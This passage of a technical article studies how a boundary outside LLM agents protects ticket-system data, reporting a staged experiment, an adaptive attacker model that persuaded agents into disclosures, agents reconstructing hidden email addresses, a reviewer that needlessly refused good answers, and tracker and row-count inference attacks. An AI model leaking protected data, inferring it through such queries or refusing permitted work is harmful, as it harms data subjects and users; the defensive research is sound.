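If the ticket system accepts `[EMAIL_1]`, that becomes the stored address. The real address is lost unless the ticket's history kept it, and staff may not find out until they try to contact the reporter. A made-up address such as `kira@example.net` would be worse, because it looks real.

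#### Documented cases

The known cases involve the same mistake, but in settings forms that people use rather than in LLM agents. Khineika, in *Hide password bug fixing*, described it in Compass, a program for browsing MongoDB databases. When a user switched between connection forms, Compass changed the password to `****`, and switching back didn't restore the original. The developers have since marked the bug as fixed. Csong, in *There is a bug in the password field of the DM UI*, reported a password error after saving a form that displayed the password as asterisks, although nobody had edited that field.

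Airflow, a program that schedules data-processing jobs, had a milder version of this problem. tholar1000 found that the button for testing a saved connection sent `***` as the actual password, so the test failed. The stored password was intact because Airflow used the mask only for the test.

An agent could do this on a larger scale than a person, who damages one connection by pressing "save". If an agent updates 300 tickets with full replacements, it could overwrite 300 addresses.

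#### Guarding, refusing or restoring

The write guard prevents this. If it covers `reporter_email`, the boundary removes the masked value from a partial update or refuses a full replacement, so the ticket system keeps the real address.

In OBPE, masking and write-guard rules name their fields separately, so somebody must keep them consistent. Let M be the set of masked fields and W the set of fields the agent may write. The guard covers every masked field only if

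M ∩ W = ∅

No field may be in both sets. A program should check this each time the policy changes, because people forget to update such lists. OpenClaw had a manually maintained list of settings that a model could not change. The list fell behind as the platform gained new settings, so a compromised model could change some sensitive ones. Version 2026.4.23 replaced the list with an allowlist.

A guard is too strict when the agent has a legitimate reason to change a masked field, such as correcting the reporter's address. The boundary must then distinguish a returned mask from a new value. One option is to refuse any write that contains the mask. The software described in AnkaTech's *Invalid Secret Value* does this for secret settings and leaves the stored value unchanged.

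The other option is to restore the real value, as OpenClaw's *security* change 9858 does. OpenClaw replaces each secret setting with the text `__OPENCLAW_REDACTED__`. When a client writes the settings back, OpenClaw looks for this text and replaces it with the stored secret. It keeps any new secret the client has entered, and rejects the write if there is no stored secret to restore. A program can recognise this mask much more reliably than `***` because its wording is unusual.

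The restoring code in that change matches list items by position, so it can restore the wrong value when a list changes. Suppose a list contains the passwords of two mail servers, and a client deletes the first server. The second server moves into first place, so the code would give it the first server's password. Matching items by a permanent ID would avoid this.

OpenClaw now has further safeguards. Its *Config RPC (programmatic updates)* recommends partial updates, which fail if they would remove items from a list that the caller hasn't explicitly named. The caller must also identify the version of the settings it read, so OpenClaw can reject a write based on an old copy. According to *Configuration*, OpenClaw won't save a configuration as its trusted backup if it contains a placeholder such as `***` or `[redacted]`, so a mask that gets through the other checks shouldn't end up in the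 backup used for repair.

Free text is harder to protect. To add a line to the description of OPS-214, the agent normally sends back the whole description, with `[API_KEY]` where the key was. The guard can't cover `description` without blocking the edit. Losing an exposed key from a ticket does little harm, but pattern masking may also have hidden an order number by mistake, and the edit would then permanently delete it. Numbered placeholders would let the boundary restore each value. Having the agent write a comment instead is simpler and leaves the description unchanged.

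Stripped records are also a risk when a write replaces the whole record. The health-data standard FHIR recommends that servers tag incomplete records so that they don't accidentally overwrite complete ones. In the discussion *SUBSETTED tags and create/update*, Johnson (2021) asked whether servers should also reject writes that carry the tag. Rejection is safer for an agent because a model may ignore a warning tag or leave it out of the record it sends back.

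## A controlled test that added the layers one at a time

The comparison of controls for OPS-214 is based on reasoning about one invented ticket. Millstone and colleagues also tested their prototype on working agents. In one part of the experiment, they turned on the controls in stages, which gives a rough idea of how much protection each stage added.

### Tasks, models and trials

The experiment had 71 tasks on imitation versions of the ticket systems Jira and ServiceNow, filled with synthetic records. Some tasks were close variants, such as two wordings of one request, so Millstone and colleagues sorted the tasks into 35 scenario groups. The agents ran on four models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini.

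All four models attempted every task in three setups. In the first, the agent had no data-handling rules. In the second, its prompt contained six such rules, and in the third it had the same six rules and the full boundary. Sonnet also ran in five further setups: the boundary without the prompt rules, three partial versions of the boundary, and a reviewer that checked the agent's messages. That makes 3 × 4 + 5 = 17 conditions. With three repeats of each task, the total was

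71 × 17 × 3 = 3,621 trials

or 213 per condition. Each trial started with a fresh copy of the records. Millstone and colleagues fixed the tasks, policies, prompts and scoring code before the first trial.

They scored each trial in three ways:

- **Trace failure:** a program found at least one of the three events described earlier in the logs (exposure in the context, an exact value in the answer or a forbidden change).
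- **Task fulfilment:** a language model judged that the agent did what the user asked, whether or not the policy allowed it.
- **Safe-useful completion:** there was no trace failure, the agent finished and tried the expected tool, and the judge found that it did the allowed work without revealing a protected fact in any wording.

Claude Opus 4.8 was the main judge, and GPT-5 also judged every trial. They agreed on disclosure in 94.5% of trials and on fulfilment in 87.2%. No person settled the disagreements, so the figures for fulfilment and safe-useful completion are less certain than those for trace failure.

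All four agent models now have successors. Anthropic has released Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Help Net Security, *Claude Sonnet 5.5 gets faster without a price hike*, 2026) and a new small model, Claude Haiku 5.5 (Free Press Journal, *Anthropic Launches Claude Haiku 5.5*). OpenAI's recent models include GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (Rojas, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, 2026) and the much cheaper GPT-6 Luna (Franzen, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, 2026).

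Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment, with these models or the original ones. A repeat would probably change the results more for agents without the boundary than for agents with it, because even a better model can't read a field that the boundary has removed. It isn't obvious whether agents without the boundary would do better or worse. Newer models may follow the six rules more closely, but in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, agents that completed more tasks also tended to collect more data they didn't need.

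### The four stages

Millstone and colleagues ran the staged comparison only on Sonnet and kept the six rules in its prompt throughout. Each row of the table includes the controls from the row above it.

| Controls in force | No trace failure | Safe-useful completion | Task fulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record controls only | 46.7% | 21.8% | 75.1% |
| Field stripping added | 69.4% | 37.6% | 70.0% |
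| Field masking and write guard added | 88.6% | 51.9% | 65.7% |
| Pattern masking added | 100% | 63.0% | 66.2% |

With record controls alone, more than half of the trials had a trace failure. Field stripping then removed protected notes from the permitted records. The next stage masked e-mail addresses from a staff directory and removed guarded fields from updates. Pattern masking caught the credentials in the remaining text.

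Safe-useful completion almost tripled even though the agents fulfilled fewer tasks. This happened because most of the tasks they fulfilled under record controls alone either involved a trace failure or failed one of the other conditions. Pattern masking had no visible downside in this test. Fulfilment rose by half a percentage point, or about one trial in 213, when Millstone and colleagues added it.

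Despite the 100% in the last row, the true failure rate could be as high as about 1.4%. That is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly 3/n when n independent trials produce no failures, and here n is 213. But variants of one scenario tend to succeed or fail together, and if each of the 35 groups counts as a single observation, the limit is about 8.6%. These limits apply only to tasks like the ones in the test. The pattern rules found every credential that the scoring counted as protected, so the test can't have included a protected password like "maple teapot" that reached the agent in ordinary text.

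### Why the ranking changes with the weighting

Millstone and colleagues base their conclusions on a calculation that counts every scenario group equally, in which pattern masking ranks as the most valuable addition. Subtracting each row from the next makes field stripping look most valuable instead.

| Added control | Simple difference | Estimate with equal groups | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
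| Field stripping | 22.7 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 to 19.1 |
| Field masking and write guard | 19.2 points | 7.8 points | 0.3 to 16.7 |
| Pattern masking | 11.4 points | 11.5 points | 2.9 to 22.3 |

The two calculations differ because the groups have very different sizes. Of the 35 groups, 23 contain a single task, while the largest contains 12. Let n<sub>g</sub> be the number of tasks in group g, and d<sub>g</sub> the average reduction in trace failures there when a control is added. If no trials are missing, then

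simple difference = Σ n<sub>g</sub>d<sub>g</sub> / 71

estimate with equal groups = Σ d<sub>g</sub> / 35

If every trial in the largest group failed before a control was added and none failed after, with no change in the other groups, the simple difference would be 12/71, or 16.9 points. Weighting the groups equally would give 1/35, or 2.9 points. A control that did the same for six groups of one task each would score 8.5 points by the first method and 17.1 by the second.

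Converting the estimates back into counts shows roughly where each control helped. For field stripping, the simple difference is equivalent to fixing about 16 of the 71 tasks, but the weighted estimate is equivalent to fixing only about 3.5 of the 35 groups, so the benefit must have been concentrated in groups with many variants. Pattern masking fixed the equivalent of eight tasks and four groups, or two tasks per group. This is close to the average for the whole test, so the weighting hardly changes its result.

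Weighting scenarios equally is better for judging how certain the results are, because 12 variants of one scenario aren't 12 independent pieces of evidence. But neither estimate gives the true value of each control. The simple difference depends on how many variants each scenario has, and the weighted estimate assumes that every scenario is equally common, which is unlikely in a real organisation. A company whose tickets are full of pasted keys would benefit more from pattern masking than one whose main problem is a private notes field.

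The three estimates can't be ranked, even cautiously, because each of the three intervals in the table contains all of them. To calculate the intervals, Millstone and colleagues drew a new set of groups at random from the original ones 10,000 times, with some groups appearing several times and others not at all, and recorded how much the estimate varied.

Overlapping intervals don't always mean that a difference is too uncertain to count, so it helps to estimate the largest difference directly. Pattern masking is 3.7 points ahead of the stage with field masking and the write guard. The widths of their intervals imply standard errors of about 4.9 and 4.2 points. Treating the two estimates as independent, the standard error of the difference is

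√(4.9² + 4.2²) ≈ 6.5 points

which gives an interval from about −9 to +16. The estimates aren't really independent, because a failure that one stage prevents is no longer there for the next stage to prevent. That would tend to make the interval wider still. The data support the claim that each stage helped, though only just for the joint stage, whose interval almost reaches zero. They don't show which stage helped most.

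The results for safe-useful completion are even less clear. It rose at every stage, but only the 11.3-point gain from pattern masking had an interval that excluded zero (0.2 to 23.7).

### Prompt rules alone

The main comparison used all four models and measured how much the full boundary adds to an agent that already has rules in its prompt.

| Share of trials | No rules | Six prompt rules | Prompt rules and boundary |
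|---|---|---|---|
| Any trace failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data entered context | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact value in the final answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change took effect | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Protected fact disclosed in any wording (main judge) | 30.0% | 8.8% | 1.6% |
| Task fulfilled (main judge) | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Safe-useful completion (main judge) | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

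The prompt rules made the agents reveal much less sensitive data in their answers, but stopped only about a third of the forbidden changes. The rules also barely changed what the agents read, because a rule about not repeating an address applies only once the address is in the context. They could have made the agents request less data, but context exposure fell by only 3 points, which suggests that this seldom happened.

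With each scenario group weighted equally, the boundary reduced trace failures by 41.2 points (95% interval 27.7 to 54.9). The simple difference was larger, at 57.4 points, for the same reason as in the staged comparison. The reduction for individual models ranged from 32.4 to 49.3 points. It didn't depend on a few unusual scenarios, as the boundary did better than the prompt rules in 23 of the 34 groups with usable data, tied in 11, and did worse in none.

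The two remaining failures with the boundary in the main comparison were e-mail addresses that agents had worked out from permitted data.

Millstone and colleagues ran Sonnet with and without the six rules to check whether the boundary works only because the prompt has already made the agent careful. The boundary cut trace failures from 59.5% to 1.0% without the rules and from 61.9% to zero with them. The two effects differed by an estimated 0.2 points, but the interval ran from −12.3 to 12.7. The boundary clearly works without the rules, but the test is too small to show whether the rules make it slightly more effective.

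Twenty of the tasks also had an adaptive attacker, Claude Opus 4.7, which could rephrase its requests over up to 15 turns. It caused a trace failure in 173 of 231 completed runs (74.9%) with prompt rules alone and in 2 of 227 (0.9%) with the boundary. The attacker knew nothing about the boundary's policy or code and didn't look for faults in the connectors, so these runs test persistent persuasion, not attacks on the boundary itself.

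### An output reviewer

Adding a reviewer to an existing agent is easier than adding a boundary with a schema for every tool, so Millstone and colleagues tested a reviewer on Sonnet. The reviewer, Claude Haiku 4.5, read each message from the agent and either passed it on or replaced it. The agent still had unrestricted access to the tools.

With the reviewer, 58.6% of trials had a trace failure, close to the 61.9% with prompt rules alone. Safe-useful completion was 19.7%, compared with 63.0% for the boundary. The reviewer also did worse on ordinary usefulness (58.7% of tasks fulfilled against 66.2%), partly because it sometimes replaced a good answer with a refusal. It needed 930 extra model calls and the boundary needed none, although Millstone and colleagues didn't measure the boundary's processing time.

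Much of this result follows from the definition of trace failure, which counts exposure and changes that happen before the reviewer reads anything. In the four-model comparison, protected data entered the context in 52.1% of trials with prompt rules. A larger model than Haiku might have made better decisions about the answers, but even a flawless reviewer couldn't have brought the trace failure rate below 52.1%.

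Reviewers may still be useful, because a separate check on outgoing text may catch what the first model lets through. AWS lists relying on a model to censor itself as a common mistake.

### What the boundary cost in unfinished work

Much of the fall in fulfilment from 79.1% to 60.9% comes from requests that the policy was supposed to stop. Millstone and colleagues had worked out in advance that the full boundary should leave five tasks unchanged, narrow the data or the update in 54, hold two for approval and refuse ten.

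| Expected treatment | Tasks | Fulfilled with the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5 | 90.0% |
| Narrowed | 54 | 71.7% |
| Held for approval | 2 | 0% |
| Refused | 10 | 0% |

The judge counted a refused request as unfinished work even if refusing it was correct. This limited the boundary to at most 59 of 71 tasks, or 83.1%. If the agents with prompt rules alone completed the 12 held or refused tasks as often as the others, those tasks account for

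12/71 × 79.1 ≈ 13.4 points

of the 18.2 lost. The remaining five points or so would be tasks in which the boundary narrowed a permitted call and the agent then did less of what the user wanted. That is only an estimate, because it depends on how often the agents with prompt rules really completed the 12 tasks.

The staged comparison is consistent with this. Record controls can already refuse and hold calls, so the later fall from 75.1% to 66.2% must come mainly from hidden data and blocked changes. Some of those losses are intended. For example, an agent that can't read a ticket's internal notes will fail when a user asks for them.

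Millstone and colleagues prefer safe-useful completion as the measure of usefulness because it gives no credit for finishing a forbidden job. With each group weighted equally, it rose by 21.8 points according to the main judge (9.5 to 35.2) and by 19.1 according to GPT-5 (6.9 to 32.2). But an employee whose agent can no longer find a colleague's address will count that as a failure even if the policy forbids the lookup, and this measure would hide it. The 60.9% is closer to what that employee would notice.

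### One stage with two controls

The test added field masking and the write guard together, so the 7.8-point gain is their combined effect. Millstone and colleagues acknowledge this and have no result that separates the two.

In the four-model table, forbidden changes took effect in 5.5% of trials with prompt rules alone. If Sonnet's rate was similar, the write guard could have prevented at most about 5.5 of the 19.2 points in the simple difference, and probably fewer, since record controls would already have refused some of the calls. Most of the gain would then come from masking. But the guard could still be important, because preventing a forbidden change may matter more than hiding an address from the model.

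Trace failure as a whole has the same problem, because it counts different kinds of harm equally. An internal note that enters the context and never appears anywhere else counts as one failure, and so does an e-mail address sent to the wrong reader or a changed priority. Millstone and colleagues largely address this problem by also reporting separate rates for the three events in the main comparison. With prompt rules, 9.5% of the failing trials (5.5 out of 57.6) involved a forbidden change, and nearly all the others involved data entering the context.

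How much the boundary helps therefore depends on whether the model reading protected data is itself a harm. An organisation that runs the model on its own computers, deletes the context afterwards and worries only about the final answer would compare 3.7% with 0.2% for exact values, or 8.8% with 1.6% for disclosures in any wording. Those are useful improvements, but far smaller than the drop from 57.6% to 0.2%. The larger drop is more relevant if another company hosts the model or if the agent writes to memory and logs.

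### Tasks written for the policy

In 66 of the 71 tasks, the boundary was supposed to change, hold or refuse something. This is sensible for a security test, since a task with nothing to protect can't show whether protection works, but it means the 41.2 points don't apply to ordinary work. If one task in ten resembled those in the test and the rest contained nothing protected, the boundary would prevent failures in about 4% of all tasks.

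The more serious gap is that the test can't measure how often the boundary wrongly blocks harmless requests, as Millstone and colleagues state. Only five tasks should have passed unchanged. A policy that wrongly refused one harmless call in 50 could easily make no errors on five tasks, but an agent that makes 40 harmless calls a day would have at least one wrongly refused on more than half of all days. A sample of ordinary tickets from a company that already uses agents would measure this rate better.

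The test also used a policy that fitted the tasks. In the main comparison, the full boundary kept all protected data out of the context, so the policy must have covered every protected field the agents would otherwise have read. An organisation that writes its own labels will miss some, and the experiment can't show how quickly protection declines as labels go wrong. A simple extension would be to remove a few labels at random, rerun the tasks and count the failures.

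### The query defect and the missing results

The simulated ticket systems had a bug in their query evaluation code. In 116 trials of the main comparison, they mishandled a query after the boundary had added its own conditions. In 65 of these trials, the filter was too broad. In the other 51, the records lost their order, which could change which records fit within the response limit.

A filter that is too broad returns extra records, which should, if anything, make leaks more likely. Leaving out all 116 trials changed the results very little: the reduction in trace failures went from 41.2 to 40.5 points, and the gain in safe-useful completion went from 21.8 to 21.4. This is a good check on the main comparison, but the same fault could also have affected the staged comparison, where the partial versions of the boundary also narrowed queries and a single trial moves the result by about half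 a point.

Another 46 outcomes in the main comparison were unknown, 22 of them because of a separate defect in the program that ran the attacker. Millstone and colleagues recalculated the reduction with all the missing outcomes counted against the boundary, then with all of them counted in its favour. The estimate ranged from 33.8 to 43.1 points, so the missing results can't explain the effect.

### The interest of Redpanda Data

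Millstone and Akidau co-wrote an earlier paper about their company's product for running agents, *The Importance of Out-of-Band Metadata for Safe Autonomous Agents* (Akidau, Rockwood and colleagues, 2026). The product includes OBPE, according to Redpanda's *CoreBreak proves agent guardrails must live outside the agent*.

The company's commercial interest probably didn't affect the trace failure counts, because a program calculates them from logs by rules fixed in advance. It could more easily have influenced the choice of tasks, policies and competing defences. For example, a single small reviewer model is a fairly weak defence to compare against, and the main measure gives credit for the one thing a reviewer can't do.

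Millstone and colleagues have released the prototype, the imitation ticket systems, the prompts, the transcripts and the analysis code, so anybody can recalculate their tables without paying for model calls. They claim results only for this prototype and only describe the commercial system. The release can't provide tasks written by somebody with no stake in the outcome, which would be the most valuable part of an independent repeat.

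### What removing one layer at a time would add

When a test adds controls one at a time, each control's score depends on when it is added. Suppose two controls can together prevent 60 failures. Only control A can prevent 20 of them, only control B can prevent ten, and either can prevent the other 30. In OPS-214, exposure of the reporter's address would be among the shared 30, since several controls could hide it.

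| Test | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|
| Add A, then B | 50 | 10 |
| Add B, then A | 20 | 40 |
| Start with both and remove one | 20 | 10 |

The order in which the layers are added can by itself reverse their ranking. Millstone and colleagues added field stripping before masking, so field stripping got the credit for any failure that both would have prevented. Their order is a natural choice because it matches the sequence in which the boundary handles a response, but other orders are possible.

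A control can also appear to prevent a disclosure when it only happened to interrupt the attack. Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, attacked small imitation LLM applications that had different defences. An application whose only defence was a usage limit disclosed no sensitive information, although it had no filter for it and the version without defences made nine disclosures. The limit of five requests a second had stopped the attack program before it reached the step that exposes the data. A slower attacker would presumably have succeeded. Similarly, if a record control refuses an agent's first call, the agent may never reach the ticket containing the notes that field stripping would have removed.

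Removing one control at a time from the full set measures how many failures return without it, which an operator needs to know before switching it off. It would also separate the effect of field masking from that of the write guard. Testing all five controls would take five new conditions, or 5 × 213 = 1,065 trials on one model, less than a third of the original experiment. Ma and Schmid ran this kind of test on SecureClaw, but with only 24 attacked cases.

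Removing one control at a time can also mislead. The 30 shared failures in the example count toward neither control's score, so two controls that fully duplicate each other would both look useless, even though removing both would do serious harm. Testing every combination avoids this, but five controls have 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 combinations, which would need 6,816 trials on a single model. A compromise that needs fewer trials would be to remove each control alone and then remove together the pairs that are likely to overlap, such as field masking and pattern masking.

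"Remove" also needs a precise definition. In *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) studied their own group's gateway for MCP tool calls. Switching off one of its stages changed between 12 and 674 of 25,000 decisions, depending on what the gateway then did with the inputs the stage would have judged. When they instead left the stage running but replaced its verdicts with a fixed answer, they found that the verdicts could affect at most 152 decisions.

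That gateway sends only doubtful inputs to the stage in question. OBPE applies field stripping and masking to every response that the policy covers, so the ambiguity should be smaller, but it remains for the write guard. Without the guard, the boundary could either forward an update with its forbidden field intact or refuse the whole update. Only the first option measures how many forbidden changes the guard prevents. The second would measure how much permitted work the guard preserves by removing the forbidden field and sending the rest.

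## What an agent can still infer from permitted data

In the experiment by Millstone and colleagues, a few agents disclosed protected facts even though every control was on and no protected data entered any agent's context. The boundary guarantees only that a stripped or fully masked value is absent from one response, so these disclosures are consistent with it. A stronger guarantee would be that nothing the agent receives depends on the hidden value.

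### Two runs that differ in one value

The stronger guarantee is called noninterference. To test it, compare two runs of the same agent in which every stored value is the same except the hidden one. Let s be the hidden value, r everything else in the system, and V(s, r) everything the agent receives. Noninterference holds if

V(s, r) = V(s′, r)

for every pair of values s and s′ and every sequence of calls. (A language model makes random choices, so both runs have to use the same ones.)

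Suppose the boundary masks `reporter_email` in OPS-214. The stored address is `dana@example.com` in run A and `kira@example.net` in run B.

| What the agent does | Run A | Run B | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads OPS-214 with a full mask | `[hidden]` | `[hidden]` | Yes |
| Searches for tickets from addresses at `example.com` | OPS-214 is in the results | OPS-214 is missing | No |
| Lists tickets under a policy that permits only staff tickets | OPS-214 is in the list | OPS-214 is missing | No |
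| Compares OPS-214 with another of Dana's tickets, using stable placeholders | The placeholders match | The placeholders differ | No |

The address stays out of the context in all four rows, but only the first row passes the test.

Some of this dependence is intended, as with the staff-only policy and the placeholders. Complete noninterference would rule out both, so a usable boundary needs exceptions for facts about hidden values that the data owner has decided to release. Millstone and colleagues treat a visible field as a deliberate release only if the policy explicitly says so.

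### Four reconstructed addresses

In four of the 1,065 trials with the full boundary active, the agent's final answer contained an exact protected email address that had never entered its context. The agents had combined a visible name with the domain's convention for addresses, such as first name, dot, last name. Some of them wrote the address while explaining why they wouldn't disclose it.

Two of the four cases occurred among the 852 trials with data-handling rules in the prompt, and two among the 213 without them. Four cases are too few to show whether the rules helped. The scoring counts only correct guesses, because a wrongly guessed address doesn't cause a trace failure, so four in 1,065 isn't the rate at which agents guess.

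Millstone and colleagues use these cases to illustrate the gap between absence and noninterference, but the cases would pass the two-run test. If only the stored address changed, the agent would still have the same name and convention and would write the same guess, which would now be wrong. So even perfect noninterference couldn't have prevented these disclosures. The boundary would also have had to hide the names or the convention, and a ticket system is hard to use without names.

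### Row counts over a hidden field

In another trial, the agent filtered on the masked email field and reported how many rows matched. It found two matches for `@partner` and one each for `yara` and `singh`. The ticket system had applied each filter to the real addresses, and the boundary masked them only in the response. The agent never received an address, but it learned that two belonged to the partner and what names they contained. A filter with both names would have shown whether they appeared in the same address.

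The program that checked the logs recorded no trace failure because no exact value had appeared. The main judge marked the answer as a disclosure, but the second judge classified it as revealing only the existence or category of protected data.

Unlike the reconstructed addresses, this case fails the two-run test, because different stored addresses would produce different counts. Correcting the total in the response doesn't help, since the count is already accurate for the records the agent may read. Hiding the total doesn't help either if the tool returns the matching records, because the agent can count them and see which ones matched.

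Each such yes-or-no answer can halve the number of possible values, so b answers can single out one value among as many as 2<sup>b</sup>. Ten answers are enough to identify one person in a directory of about 1,000.

ServiceNow, one of the two systems that the experiment imitated, had a real fault of this kind. Varonis' *Count(er) Strike* (2025) describes list pages that showed users how many records matched a filter, even if they couldn't read any of those records. A user with very little access could change the filter, watch the count and gradually work out protected data, including credentials. The Hacker News (2025) gives the fault a severity score of 8.2. Varonis reported it in February 2024, and ServiceNow issued a security update in May 2025. Varonis knew of no one who had exploited it before then.

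### The tracker problem

*The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) examines this problem in databases that answer questions about groups but are supposed to keep individual records secret. It defines a compromise as deducing confidential information from the answers, including the fact that a person does *not* have a particular value.

For example, an agent might be allowed to read everyone's name, team and role in a staff table, but not the last column. The agent can also use a reporting tool that counts the people who match any filter.

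| Name | Team | Role | HR case (hidden) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mira | Billing | Manager | Yes |
| Eli | Billing | Engineer | Yes |
| Farah | Billing | Engineer | Yes |
| Gus | Billing | Engineer | No |
| Hana | Support | Manager | No |
| Ivo | Support | Engineer | Yes |
| Jun | Support | Engineer | No |
| Kofi | Support | Engineer | No |

To protect individuals, the tool refuses to answer if fewer than two people match. It also refuses if more than six of the eight match, because subtracting that count from the total would reveal the size of the small group left over. It therefore won't count the Billing managers with an HR case. But it will answer these two questions:

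- How many people in Billing have an HR case? **3**
- How many engineers in Billing have an HR case? **2**

Mira is the only person in Billing who isn't an engineer, so she must have an HR case.

Raising the minimum to three blocks the second question, but an agent can still ask how many people in Billing are engineers (three) and how many are engineers *or* have an HR case (four). The fourth person can only be Mira. With a minimum of four, the tool would answer only about groups of exactly four people, and even that wouldn't protect her. It would answer the question about engineers or HR cases if she had a case and refuse if she didn't, so either response would reveal whether she has one.

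A tracker is a filter that gets around the size limit by padding a small group with other people. Denning and colleagues showed that one general tracker can work for everybody in a database. Let n be the number of records, k the minimum group size, and T any filter that matches between 2k and n − 2k records. For a group C that is too small to ask about,

q(C) = q(C or T) + q(C or not T) − q(everyone)

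where q is a count or a sum. The first two terms include the members of C twice and everyone else once, so subtracting the total leaves C. In the staff table with a minimum of two, "works in Support" is a general tracker. For Billing managers with an HR case, it gives 5 + 4 − 8 = 1.

Denning and colleagues found that almost all databases have a general tracker, usually one that is easy to find. More varied records are more useful for statistics but also make a tracker more likely. Very strict size limits make the statistics useless and may still not protect the records.

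*Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this weakness in agents that analyse databases. In the paper's example, a user asks for the total tax paid in all regions, then for the total without the North region, which has one taxpayer. The difference is that person's tax. The access policy approves both queries because it checks them separately. A user can also give the agent a general goal and let it plan the queries, so the user doesn't need to know about trackers. Wang and colleagues found the weakness in at least three of the six systems they tested.

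### Possible defences and their costs

Millstone and colleagues name several possible defences, but their release tested none of them.

**Forbidding filters on hidden fields** would have prevented the row-count case and the questions about HR cases. The boundary must still let the policy's own filters, such as the staff-only rule, use those fields. The ban must also cover sorting and full-text search, which can reveal hidden values. The main drawback is that a support agent could no longer find a ticket by the email address a caller gives.

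ServiceNow adopted a partial version that lets administrators block filters such as "starts with" and "contains" while still allowing exact matches. Varonis reported that ServiceNow would soon block the broader filters by default, so customers would have to create exceptions for users who need them. If exact matches remain available, a user can still confirm a guessed value.

This rule wouldn't prevent the inference in the tax example, where the filter uses the region, which is visible, and the total is computed from hidden values. Sums and averages of hidden fields need a separate rule.

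**Minimum group sizes** prevent queries from accidentally revealing one person's data, as when a manager asks for the average salary of a one-person team. They do little against a tracker attack, which combines the results of several permitted queries to work out one person's data, and they also block statistics for small teams.

**Rounded or noisy counts.** If the reporting tool rounds to the nearest five, the counts of three and two in Billing become five and zero. The rounded counts still differ, so anyone comparing them can still make the inference about Mira. Rounding hides a difference only when both counts round to the same number, and adding known people to the group can push one count across the rounding threshold.

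Random noise is harder to exploit. Denning and Schlorer, in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases*, discuss it as a way to protect individuals in statistics. Differential privacy makes the protection measurable. As Lahjouji and Colaco explain, it requires that adding or removing one record barely changes the probability of any output. For two databases D and D′ that differ in one record, and a set of possible outputs O,

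P(M(D) ∈ O) ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> · P(M(D′) ∈ O)

where M is the program that answers the query. This is a softer form of the two-run test, and a smaller ε gives more protection. The privacy losses of separate answers add up, so an organisation can set a total for a whole session.

If the total ε is 1 and the agent needs ten counts, each count gets an ε of 0.1. The usual method then adds noise with a standard deviation of about 14. That much noise hardly matters in a count of 10,000 customers, but it makes counts from an eight-person staff table meaningless.

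**Query budgets.** A limit on the number of queries slows down this kind of search, but ten queries can still be enough to identify one person among 1,000, and many ordinary tasks need more than ten. The boundary must also keep a query history across sessions and agents, because two agents could each make one of a pair of queries that are revealing together. Lahjouji and Colaco list privacy accounting over a whole session as an open problem.

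Denning and colleagues concluded that a database can't provide both complete secrecy and exact statistics for every group a user might choose. This seriously constrains an agent that produces reports. A ticket agent mostly needs individual records, so it's probably best to start by forbidding filters on hidden fields and allowing exact matches only where a task requires them.

### Following data after the agent has read it

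Information-flow control addresses a related problem, which is where data may go once the agent has it. Denning and Denning, in *Data Security*, already treated flow controls and inference controls as separate safeguards. In an LLM agent, flow control typically works like this:

1. Each value has a label, such as "public" or "legal department only".
2. The agent's context takes on the restrictions of everything in it.
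3. Whatever the model writes inherits the context's label.
4. Before a tool call, a program outside the model checks whether the destination may receive data with that label.

According to *SPA* (2026), the 2025 agent system FIDES keeps one label for the secrecy of the context and another for its trustworthiness, and checks each tool call against both.

Suppose an agent may read the internal notes in OPS-214 but mustn't pass them to the customer. If it writes "the lawyers are involved" in a public comment, the program blocks the comment because of its label, regardless of the wording. The three controls could prevent this leak only by withholding the notes from the agent or blocking all its public comments.

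The labels can easily become too strict. For example, after reading one legal note, the agent can't write to the customer even about the billing export. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes this problem and a remedy, in which the model that plans the task never reads the restricted content. FIDES and another system, CaMeL, use this method, which is similar to using reference IDs.

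Sometimes the agent has to release part of what it has read. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that flow control can allow specified exceptions, but that it is hard to decide which parts of the context need separate labels because a language model mixes text from many sources. In FlowSeal, Shim and colleagues let the checking model decide on these exceptions.

#### Environment Steering

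*Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tracks which records contributed to an action instead of giving the whole context one label. The system stores prompts, tool calls and tool outputs as database tables. Before a tool call or final answer goes out, the system checks the proposed data and its sources against a policy. In one example, an answer may contain a social security number only if the number belongs to the patient the user asked about. If the check fails, the system blocks the action and returns the reason so the agent can try again with permitted data.

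Summers and colleagues compared the system with nine other defences on four benchmarks. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 30–74% to 0.2–14%, depending on the benchmark, and task success improved by up to 12.7%. The feedback probably explains much of that improvement, because with it a blocked agent can still finish its task.

These are strong results, but they come from policies written for the benchmarks' own tasks. A language model generated most of these policies from a small set of examples, and people checked them. The policy for social security numbers searches the answer for the exact number, so a similar policy for diagnoses would miss a paraphrase. Summers and colleagues leave rules about multi-step sequences to future work, and a tracker is such a sequence.

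#### Where the labels stop helping

An agent's choice of action can leak a secret even if no secret text leaves the system. Suppose an agent sends "Please call us" if a contract is under legal review and "All is well" if it isn't. Both sentences are public, but the choice between them reveals whether the contract is under review. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that the secrecy guarantee of FIDES doesn't cover leaks through such choices. The paper's own design also labels the condition behind each choice, which prevents more leaks but restricts more of the agent's harmless actions. The paper proves noninterference for every agent program that its language can express.

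Information-flow control could also have prevented leaks through the row counts. If a count carries the label of every field used in the filter, a count based on email addresses is as restricted as the addresses. Lahjouji and Colaco conclude that, of the mechanisms they surveyed, only information-flow control covers leaks that build up across steps and sessions.

That is true only while the results keep their strict labels. A reporting tool is of little use if nobody may read its totals, so somebody will mark them as releasable. The agent can then subtract one releasable total from another, and the labels will not show that the difference is one person's tax.

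### Whether a guessable address was ever secret

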